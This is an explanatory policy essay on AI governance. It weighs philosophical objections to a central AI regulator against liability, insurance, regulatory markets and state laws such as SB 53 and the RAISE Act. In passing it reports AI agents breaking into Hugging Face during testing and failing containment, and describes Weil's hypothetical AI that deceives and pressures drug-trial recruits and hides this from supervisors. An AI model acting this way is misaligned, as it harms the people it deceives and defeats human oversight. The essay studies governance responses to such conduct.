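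None of this shows that ordinary voters would choose well. In a 1953 essay quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), Dahl admitted that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". Secrecy had let a few people make decisions that affected enormous numbers of others, and he thought traditional theories of democracy offered no rational answer. More recently, van Buuren concluded in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons are not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of what nuclear strategy requires. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, the technology itself may concentrate power even without a regulator.

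Dahl also distinguishes delegated authority from guardianship, which helps a regulator's supporters. The American officials who handled nuclear weapons held delegated authority, under political controls that worked at least to some extent. They could abuse it, and he regarded that as a serious problem. Under guardianship, the people give up their authority permanently and can recover it only by revolution. By this test, an agency that a legislature can abolish is not a body of guardians.

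### Estlund on expertise and authority

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that even if officials really do know best, their right to rule is still in question. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis.

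Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. He leaves the list of disqualified views open, but it would include those of people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe their race should rule others. A mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, a government could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that the pope knows it. Likewise, an AI safety researcher may be right that a model is too dangerous to release, but that doesn't entitle her to block the release while other reasonable people doubt her judgement.

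The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point about bare majorities, but Estlund doesn't base his case on numbers. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considers giving economists extra votes. He takes no position on whether economists know best, and argues that the plan fails as long as some citizens could reasonably doubt that they do.

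*Political Authority and Expertise* raises a difficulty for both of them, which is that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. This objection is about knowledge rather than authorisation, and critics of regulation can also draw on Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central authority can gather what millions of separate people know.

Estlund's own theory supports critics of an AI regulator less than his slogan suggests. He compares democracy to a jury. A jury can convict an innocent person, yet private citizens may not break that person out of prison, because a fair trial tends to reach the right verdict and people can accept the procedure. Similarly, he thinks a properly passed tax law binds people even if it taxes them more than is just, at least within limits. By the same reasoning, an AI law passed by an elected legislature would bind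 a developer who correctly believed it was too strict. The regulator's authority would come from the legislature's vote and would cover only what the legislature had decided. A law that simply told officials to keep AI safe would leave nearly all the decisions to them.

### Kant and Mill on benevolent rulers

Critics who invoke enlightened dictatorship object to a ruler's power even when he uses it kindly. Kant gave the classic reason in *Theory and Practice* (1793). He argued that people disagree about what happiness is, and that each may pursue it in his own way. Even if he means well, a ruler who decides how his subjects ought to be happy, as a father does for young children, leaves them with no rights at all. Kant called this paternal government "the greatest conceivable despotism".

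Kant's principle lets people pursue happiness as they see fit only if they leave others the same freedom under a general law. He therefore accepted coercion that stops one person from violating another's freedom, and thought this was the purpose of public law. He judged such laws by asking whether a whole people could possibly agree to them. They could agree to a war tax on everyone, even if many thought the war unnecessary, but not to a tax on some landowners that spared others of the same class. A safety law could therefore pass Kant's test if it applied to every frontier developer, but would fail if it exempted a favoured company.

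According to Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, Kant also used the word "despotism" in some of his writings to mean that the same person both makes the laws and carries them out. An agency that writes its own safety standards and then enforces them comes close to this, however well it treats people. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the main standards into law.

Taylor, a scholar at the University of California, Davis, argues that Kant consistently supported enlightened absolutism as a stage in which the monarch himself would begin the move to democratic self-government.

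John Stuart Mill was more worried about what good rulers do to the people they govern. In chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he disputes the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. He first points out that the saying assumes a despot who knows in detail what is happening in every branch of government and every district, or who can find large numbers of honest and able people to do the work.

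Mill then granted all of this for the sake of argument. The result would be one man of superhuman energy managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Mill argued that few people take the trouble to think about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He concluded that in a fairly advanced country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it weakens people's capacity to resist. He thought the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

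Mill considered whether a despot might avoid this by allowing a free press and local self-government. Sooner or later public opinion would turn against one of his policies. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or face a lasting conflict with his people.

An AI regulator would leave citizens to govern themselves in everything else, so Mill's argument applies to it only weakly. The more likely danger is that legislators and journalists would stop following AI closely because they assumed the experts were handling it. Whether that happened would depend on how the regulator behaved. If it published its test results and reasons, the public would have more to think about than it does when companies keep them secret.

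Mill's one exception was for an extreme emergency, when a free nation might grant absolute power for a limited time, but only to remove obstacles to its own freedom. Supporters of an emergency stop for dangerous models could appeal to this exception, but it would not justify a permanent agency with the same powers.

### Howard's argument against licensing

Howard's 2023 essay against licensing contains all four strands of the objection. He wrote it for the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, so he is addressing people who take the dangers seriously. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary and might let incumbents capture a fairly valuable market, which society could tolerate.

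Howard begins with the difference between having a model and using it through a company's service. He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. So a safety rule can only work by keeping the model itself from the public and offering a restricted version, such as a chatbot. People with the full model can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build better models, while outsiders cannot, so the gap between the two groups grows.

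Anyone who wants power or money will then compete for access to the full model, because they can't keep up without it. A model consists of numbers that anyone can copy, so some people will steal it or bribe an employee for a copy. Rich companies and governments will train their own. Others will seek jobs at the companies that own the models, or in the government departments that make the decisions. Howard expects power-seekers to end up in charge of both.

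He thinks licensing makes this worse because a new developer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones. Established companies would face less competition and have a strong reason to influence the people who grant permission. The licensing board, which he calls undemocratic, might become the most powerful group in the world. He adds that it would need surveillance of computers everywhere to enforce its decisions, since volunteers could link their gaming machines over the internet and train a model together.

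Howard ends with an appeal to history. For most of the past, societies kept education and power for an elite because they thought it was safer. Enlightenment thinkers took the risk of offering schooling and the vote to everyone, and he believes the results proved them right. He wants people to take a similar risk with AI by supporting openly released models, so that more people can look for threats and defend against them, as they already do in computer security. He still accepts binding rules for high-risk uses of AI and wants disclosure whenever someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

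One weakness of the argument is that Howard claims both that models will leak no matter what governments do and that licensing will confine them to a dangerous few. Both can be true if only criminals and the very rich get the leaked copies, but he also predicts that people will pass copies to their friends. If models spread that widely, the licensed companies would have less power over everyone else.

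The comparison with the vote is also imperfect, because one foolish vote has almost no effect among millions, whereas one person with a model that could design a pathogen might kill a great many people. Howard may be right that most people would use such a model well, but that is not enough unless defenders can stop the few who would not. Computer security gives some support to his optimism, since programmers can often fix a flaw soon after someone finds it, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

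Howard argued that developing a model could not be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against this, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. Howard could reply that an agent with tools and a network connection is already in use, but then rules about use would have to cover what happens inside the developer's laboratory before release.

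He also reassured readers that "We have time", citing a forecast that gave transformative artificial general intelligence less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. It is too early to know whether the forecast was right, but the reassurance is less convincing now that systems short of that standard have already led OpenAI to pause training.

Howard's estimate of costs is also out of date. He thought that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025 starts at $1 billion a year. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that far fewer companies can now afford to compete. He acknowledged that costs might rise, and said that theft would then become the only way to compete.

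Howard's concern about unequal access has held up better. Openly released models have overtaken the GPT-4 of 2023, but the leading companies still keep their best models to themselves. They do this in the United States, which has no federal licensing board, so licensing cannot be the main cause of the gap. Howard mentions other causes, including Google's data and its own chips. His claim that a licence would make the gap wider and harder to close is still plausible if the licence is expensive to obtain.

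### Populist versions of the objection

Norman Lewis made a more populist case in *The public has been shut out of the AI debate*, published in the online magazine Spiked in November 2023, after the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He complains that governments and experts set the agenda without consulting the public. He compares President Biden's executive order on AI to a "monarchical decree", because Biden used a Cold War law to avoid going through Congress. He also criticises Thierry Breton, an unelected European commissioner at the time, for telling technology companies "I am the enforcer". Lewis thinks governments might have paid more attention to job losses and faulty facial recognition than to superintelligence if they had asked the public.

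Lewis's objection is strongest against the executive order, which imposed duties on companies without a new vote in Congress. These duties were mild, however. Developers of potentially dangerous models had to tell the government they were training them and share safety test results. His claim that the European Commission was regulating AI without democratic control is much weaker, since the elected European Parliament had produced its own version of the AI Act. He also insists that AI does not threaten humanity, but his complaint about consultation does not depend on this, and the public he wants consulted might disagree with him.

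From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a polemic against the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, makes the most extreme version of the charge. It accuses them of wanting total control, but concedes that their plan would work "if not stopped by legislators, voters, or courts", which are checks that a totalitarian government would not tolerate. It also accepts that the plan targets AI and hardware companies and leaves ordinary users alone. Its more serious objection is that officials would later press those companies to censor individuals, as it says happened with social media. Enforcement might spread in this way without any official inspecting a private home.

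By 2026 people were directing the objection at companies as well as governments, as the Free Systems essay did with Anthropic. Critics close to the White House complained that OpenAI's preferred rules would protect the largest developers. That complaint repeats the objection's argument about regulatory capture but includes little of Howard's philosophy.

### Delegation and the prevention of harm

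The best reply to the authorisation strand is that democracies already give experts this kind of power. Elected legislatures pass laws that let agencies, rather than voters, decide whether a new heart drug is safe or an aircraft's wing is strong enough, and they can change those laws if the agencies do badly. Few people would call an aviation regulator a dictatorship because its engineers are unelected. An AI regulator created this way would have delegated authority in Dahl's sense, and the law behind it would have the kind of authority that Estlund defends.

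Critics can answer that a power may be recoverable in law but not in practice. Changing a US federal statute takes both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, and the industry may lobby to keep a rule that protects it. Howard fears that a society that starts to centralise control may be unable to turn back. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination would also require that people have continuing control over a power, not just a chance to abolish it. These objections are reasons to build in reviews and expiry dates, but they do not show that delegation is illegitimate, since by the same reasoning aviation regulation would be illegitimate too.

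Supporters also reject the charge of paternalism. A rule is paternalistic if it restricts people for their own good, but requiring a licence for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic restricts a developer to protect strangers, most of whom never agreed to the risk. Kant's condition about the freedom of others permits such rules. In this respect, the case for licensing such a model is stronger than it is for many drugs, since banning an unapproved drug can stop an informed adult from taking a risk that falls mainly on himself.

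The reply covers only some of what an AI regulator might do. If it banned companion chatbots because it thought lonely adults should find human friends, it would be acting like Kant's paternal government. Many rules would protect both users and other people. A limit on medical advice from chatbots, for example, protects the person who asks and also a child whose parent follows the advice. A legislature that wants to avoid the charge of paternalism can confine the regulator to preventing serious harm to other people, though officials may later try to expand that mandate.

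In their best answer, the objectors accept that governments may prevent harm to others, but ask how much risk of harm justifies a ban. Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, and a regulator that allowed none would have to ban cars. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 5 million people. It would cause an expected 500 deaths a year, so on average it would save more lives than it takes. Some people would release it for that reason, while others would refuse because they give extra weight to catastrophes or object to risking the lives of people who gain nothing. Knowing the figures exactly would not settle this disagreement, as in Dahl's example of the two nuclear strategies.

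A legislature could decide how much risk to accept and leave the measurement to experts. It might forbid the release of any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a million deaths. But AI risk is so hard to measure that officials would still have to make value judgements. One careful team may put the chance at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000. An official who has to choose between these estimates is deciding how cautious the country should be, even if the law has fixed the limit. Better testing would reduce this discretion, but it may remain large for a new kind of model.

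The objectors are right that AI safety officials would make moral choices for other people. Bank supervisors do too. As Tarullo pointed out, Congress has never told them how safe banks should be. Anyone who accepts bank supervisors' discretion but rejects an AI regulator's has to explain the difference, perhaps by pointing to how much more an AI regulator might control. Without a regulator, company executives would make these choices, and voters have even less say over executives than they would have over a public agency.

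## The case for binding rules without a central regulator

Advocates of dispersed enforcement would have judges, insurers, private auditors and existing agencies enforce binding rules, rather than leave these choices to company executives or a central agency. They disagree about who should do most of the enforcing, and about whether that enforcer should act before or after an accident.

### Lawsuits and strict liability

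Courts already enforce some rules against AI developers. Under tort law, anyone a company wrongfully injures can sue for compensation, and if the company loses and refuses to pay, a court can seize its assets. No agency has to approve the product first or decide which cases to bring. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) reports that seven families sued frontier developers in November 2025, claiming that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

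The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this standard is too lenient. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests would probably escape liability if a criminal got round its safeguards and used the model for an enormous scam, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

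Some activities carry strict liability instead. Anyone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI the same way. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill on this principle. Under the bill, following the industry's usual practice would be no defence, so developers would have a reason to look for better precautions than their rivals use. Juries would also no longer need to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

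### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability still can't make a company pay more than it has, which was one of Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation in some cases. To address this, Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a smaller accident reveals that risk, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

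He imagines an AI system that has to recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million.

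The award is the right size only if deployments this dangerous reliably lead to such a lawsuit. A 0.2% risk means one catastrophe in every 500 deployments, on average. If all 500 led to a $2 billion award, developers would pay $1 trillion, the same as the harm from that one catastrophe. If only half did, each award would have to be $4 billion.

Courts also have to be able to collect the money. Suppose they can get at most $10 billion from a developer and its insurer. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, they could charge developers for catastrophes costing up to $10 trillion, but if there are only ten, the limit is $100 billion, a tenth of the harm in the drug example. Weil uses the same two ratios and concedes that with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages would probably not deter the most extreme risks. If near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider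 requiring approval before release. His case against a central licensing body therefore depends partly on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe, which nobody knows.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts this possibility in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law article. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

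Existing law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Judges also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and the ratio in the drug example is 200 to 1. There is also no precedent for making a defendant pay damages for a catastrophe that never happened, so Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the idea.

A jury would also have to estimate the risk. If the victims' expert puts it at 0.2% and the developer's expert at 0.002%, the punitive award could be $2 billion or $20 million. Weil points out that a regulator needs the same estimate and has to make it before a failure has provided evidence about the system. That is a good reply, but a regulator could apply one estimate to everybody, whereas two juries might disagree about the same model.

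### Who should pay for a customer's crime

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes during testing and starts defrauding people. He objects to making it pay for what customers do. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and an electricity company isn't liable for crimes people commit with its electricity. He compares a developer to someone who finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether that person should be liable for everything anyone ever does with it.

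The comparison with electricity is weaker for models that developers run on their own servers. A power company can't tell from the current what a customer is doing, but these developers can look for criminal requests and refuse them. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards a frontier developer should provide. His argument is more persuasive for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't watch what people do with them. He expects any liability for misuse to become strict liability in practice for those developers, since it would always have been safer not to release the model for download.

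He also doubts that the courts do this work well. Most cases are dismissed or settled, so they leave no precedent to guide other companies. Roughly half the money awarded goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas a federal programme for vaccine injuries pays an estimated 85% to victims. Lawyers also tend to pursue the richest company involved, which in AI will often be the frontier developer, even if a company that built a product on the developer's model was more to blame.

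Lawsuits can't address some harms. No particular person can sue when AI-generated misinformation distorts an election. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another then rushes out a dangerous product, the first company has added to the risk, but no court would hold it liable. Weil acknowledges both problems and wants other policies to cover them.

### Compulsory insurance

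A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a reckless or overconfident company may not consider the risk of one. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for its risks as soon as it takes them. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, and an insurer would examine the developer's models and safety practices before naming a price. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the insurer also keep monitoring the developer and have the power to require it to fix problems. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model would lead to a new assessment. Officials would only have to check that developers had enough cover and that insurers could pay claims.

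An insurer can stop an activity as effectively as an official can. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require liability cover, so tankers that lost it could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. If no insurer would cover a new AI model at a price its developer could afford, compulsory insurance would have the same effect as refusing a licence. Weil admits that compulsory insurance is therefore a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. Voters would have no direct control over the insurer's decision, though Weil wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

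Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm by more than this moral hazard increases it. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for safety research. They have also charged too little to win customers, and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that mainly hurt people outside the insured company.

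Trout therefore recommends making insurance compulsory only for catastrophes, and stopping developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. The ideal insurer would be a specialised monopoly covering a few major developers, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. This would give much of a central regulator's work to one private body owned by the companies it checked.

Even a large insurer can't cover the worst cases. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil concedes that no private fund could pay that much. Once a catastrophe is large enough to bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about how much larger it might be. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. This would make more money available to pay each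 judgment and give every company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. Reti and Weil suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens.

These schemes raise the limit without removing it. Weil would keep some public oversight for the risks that insurance premiums don't reflect, and these are the risks supporters of a central regulator worry about most. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, would reduce the catastrophic risks too. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, since it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment.

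### Rules on harmful uses

Lawmakers could instead regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone, as Montgomery and Howard proposed in 2023. Police would investigate AI fraud under existing fraud laws, and a medical regulator would decide when a hospital may rely on an AI diagnosis. No new agency would need power over all AI, and each enforcer would already know its field.

Ball supports enforcing existing laws against criminals who use AI, but sees problems with relying on rules about use. Many of these rules, including Colorado's 2024 AI law and parts of the EU's AI Act, apply before any harm occurs and require companies to assess the risks of each application. This can create paperwork across the whole economy without settling what counts as responsible use. Dividing enforcement among many agencies doesn't necessarily mean less regulation. A rule for everyone who uses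 AI in hiring could affect thousands of employers, far more than the handful of companies affected by a rule for frontier developers.

He is also concerned about scale. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to investigate each one at taxpayers' expense. The developer might have no duty to change the model, even though one change might prevent most of the frauds.

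### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) want developers to buy their oversight from private companies. They start from two problems. Governments struggle to turn a goal such as safety into technical tests that keep up with AI. Industry bodies can write such tests, but the public has no control over them. This lack of control matters little when everyone wants the same thing, such as steam boilers that don't explode, but much more when a standard has to define a fair hiring decision or an acceptable risk.

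Their solution is for governments to choose the goals and for licensed private regulators to find ways of achieving them. They illustrate it with the danger that a model might help terrorists make biological weapons:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses.
2. A public expert group licenses companies whose methods can give high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
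3. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays its fees. The companies compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them have to meet the government's standard.
4. The expert group keeps checking their work, and can suspend or withdraw a licence.

Private regulators could also collect fines if the government authorised them to. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investors and engineers who would not work for a government, and to produce better methods of testing. A private regulator could seek licences in several countries, so a developer might meet every country's requirements with one set of tests while each country kept its own goals.

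The plan moves much of the technical work out of government but leaves the hardest judgement there. In the example, the expert group would decide what "high confidence" means. The enlightened dictatorship objection therefore applies to this group too, even though the group would never inspect developers itself.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among private regulators might fail if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, because there may be too little business to support several regulators. Frontier AI is close to that situation. They also argue that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, but that advantage disappears when there are fewer developers than regulators. Competing private regulators therefore look better suited to self-driving cars or banking, which they also discuss, than to the few companies at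 the frontier.

### Ball's opt-in certification

Ball draws on regulatory markets but makes participation voluntary for developers. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers about once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort over harm others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The developer would still be subject to other laws and could still be held liable for what it did with its own models.

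Joining is voluntary, so a developer that stays out breaks no rule but remains exposed to lawsuits. If it expected misuse claims to cost $50 million a year and certification to cost $80 million, it would probably stay out. Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern misuse, but his plan depends on developers fearing lawsuits. The strict liability that Weil wants would make certification more attractive.

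Ball prefers this plan to a central regulator partly because of lobbying. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and many others, some of whom belong to very powerful interest groups. A single agency with general authority over frontier AI would become what he calls a "chokepoint", where any of these groups could seek rules to slow its competitors. Lawyers might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to review all legal advice from AI. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and an agency would let them avoid the decision by presenting it as a technical one.

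This is a good argument against an agency with a broad mandate. It is weaker against one that could act only on risks such as biological weapons, since lawyers would gain little by lobbying it. Ball limits his own commission in a similar way, letting it judge whether a private body is technically capable of certifying developers but giving it no broad power to make rules. A legislature could limit a central regulator too. The regulator's mandate might later grow, but that risk applies equally to Ball's commission.

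Ball's plan also creates a danger that developers will choose whichever private body is easiest to satisfy. His main safeguard is collective punishment. If companies A and B both use a lenient certifier and one of B's models causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its legal protection along with B. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier they know to be lax. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt and wants the commission to use it only after serious misconduct. But there are so few frontier developers that one certifier might cover most of the industry. The commission might then hesitate to revoke its licence, much as governments hesitate to let a large bank fail.

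Weil doubts that the threat would be enough under either private scheme. A certifier needs its clients to come back, so competition rewards leniency. The government can spot a lenient certifier only if it has officials who know enough to question the certifier's technical judgements and are independent enough to resist powerful companies. If it could find such people, it would need private certifiers much less. He prefers insurers because they lose their own money when they are wrong. The product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest advice about electricity because they paid when buildings burned down.

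| | Compulsory insurance | Regulatory markets | Opt-in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | Insurers, through their prices and conditions | Government sets the goal and private regulators choose the methods | Private bodies, under a government licence |
| What does a lenient checker risk? | Its own capital | Its licence | Its licence and its clients' legal protection |
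| What must officials judge? | How much cover to require and whether insurers can pay | Whether private regulators achieve the goal | Whether private bodies are competent and honest |

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows the risk of letting manufacturers do safety checks for a regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new type of airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

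Hadfield and Clark treat the 737 MAX case as a warning for their own proposal. They describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded and inadequate, and note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported this before the crashes. The people checking the plane worked for Boeing, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be independent companies. That difference is important, but a private regulator would still depend on developers' fees.

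The credit-rating agencies that misjudged securities before the 2008 financial crisis are therefore a closer comparison. They were separate companies, but the sellers of the securities chose and paid them. They were also legally protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Hadfield and Clark's plan would add that oversight, but the FAA's record shows that the legal power to supervise is not enough.

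The Boeing case doesn't favour a central regulator either. The FAA was one, and it had the power to keep the aircraft on the ground. A central AI regulator that couldn't hire enough engineers would be just as tempted to let developers test their own models. Under any of these arrangements, some public body needs enough money and expertise to discover a failed check before people are hurt.

### Ostrom and polycentric governance

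Supporters of dispersed enforcement can also appeal to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on polycentric governance, in which many independent centres make and enforce rules, often at different levels. Hadfield and Clark use "polycentric" similarly, for a system that relies on many bodies between the government and the companies it regulates.

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes communities that managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations without private owners or direct control by a central government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count the cows, and anyone who cheated was using up grass that the others needed.

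Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements had several features in common. It was clear who belonged to the group and what resource they shared. The rules suited local circumstances, and most people affected by the rules could help change them. The monitors answered to the users or were users themselves. Penalties began small and rose with repeated or serious breaches, and members had a cheap way to settle disputes. Governments respected the group's right to organise. In larger systems, local groups operated within wider ones.

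Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. The leading developers are few and deal with each other often enough to notice some kinds of bad behaviour. But they keep much of their work secret, and developers in other countries can ignore the group's rules. A disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, whereas a villager who overgrazed the pasture harmed the neighbours who enforced the rules. A small penalty for a first breach may be enough for overgrazing, but it would come far too late if the breach released a pathogen. Ostrom's cases show that people can sometimes enforce rules well without a central authority, but they are weak evidence that AI companies could do so to protect everyone else.

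### The coercion that remains

Critics of this position point out that all of these arrangements depend on the state. A court needs officials who can seize a company's assets, and compulsory insurance works only if somebody can stop an uninsured developer. Ball, who relies on private bodies more than most, calls the government commission that licenses them "the source of all authority" they would hold. Even his voluntary certificates are valuable only because courts could otherwise order a developer to pay.

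The choice is therefore about how to divide the power to coerce developers. When several insurers or auditors can approve a model, a developer that one of them wrongly turns away can try another, so no single official's mistake or grudge can stop it. But a reckless developer can also look for the most lenient insurer or auditor. A single licensing agency would prevent this, but if it wrongly rejected a safe model, the developer could turn only to the courts.

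## Which enforcement tasks need a single authority

Whether frontier AI needs a central regulator depends on what goes wrong when several bodies share the power to enforce a rule, and that varies by task. Suppose a law requires developers to keep their models from escaping a test environment. Somebody has to write the rule, obtain information about what a developer is doing, detect an escape, judge whether it broke the rule, and punish the developer if it did. Somebody may also have to stop the model before it does more damage. One body could do all six tasks, but existing laws divide them, and most of the bills before the US Congress would too.

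### Who does the work under existing laws

The European Union has the most centralised system. Article 88 of its AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties.

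Even so, others also have a role in enforcement. Independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model under Article 90, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules about particular uses of AI, such as hiring.

California has no comparable body. Its law SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the state attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

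SB 53 lets developers write many of the rules themselves, because it binds each one to its own framework. A developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking this part of the law.

New York followed with the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the two states started far apart on definitions, duties and penalties, but that an amendment demanded by the governor brought New York's law much closer to California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

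Illinois based its SB 315, enacted in mid-2026, on these two laws and also backed it with civil penalties. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* identifies it as the first state law to require outside audits, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as annual and independent. The state therefore does not have to employ everyone who looks for breaches.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have relied much more on outsiders. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This resembles Ball's opt-in certification.

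These laws are too new to show which division of tasks works best. European officials have been able to fine model providers only since August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. For now, the comparison has to rest mainly on the powers each law grants.

### What Congress is considering

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have applied to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq. These developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body in the Commerce Department. Private organisations licensed by CAISI would have audited them. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. FedScoop's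 *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

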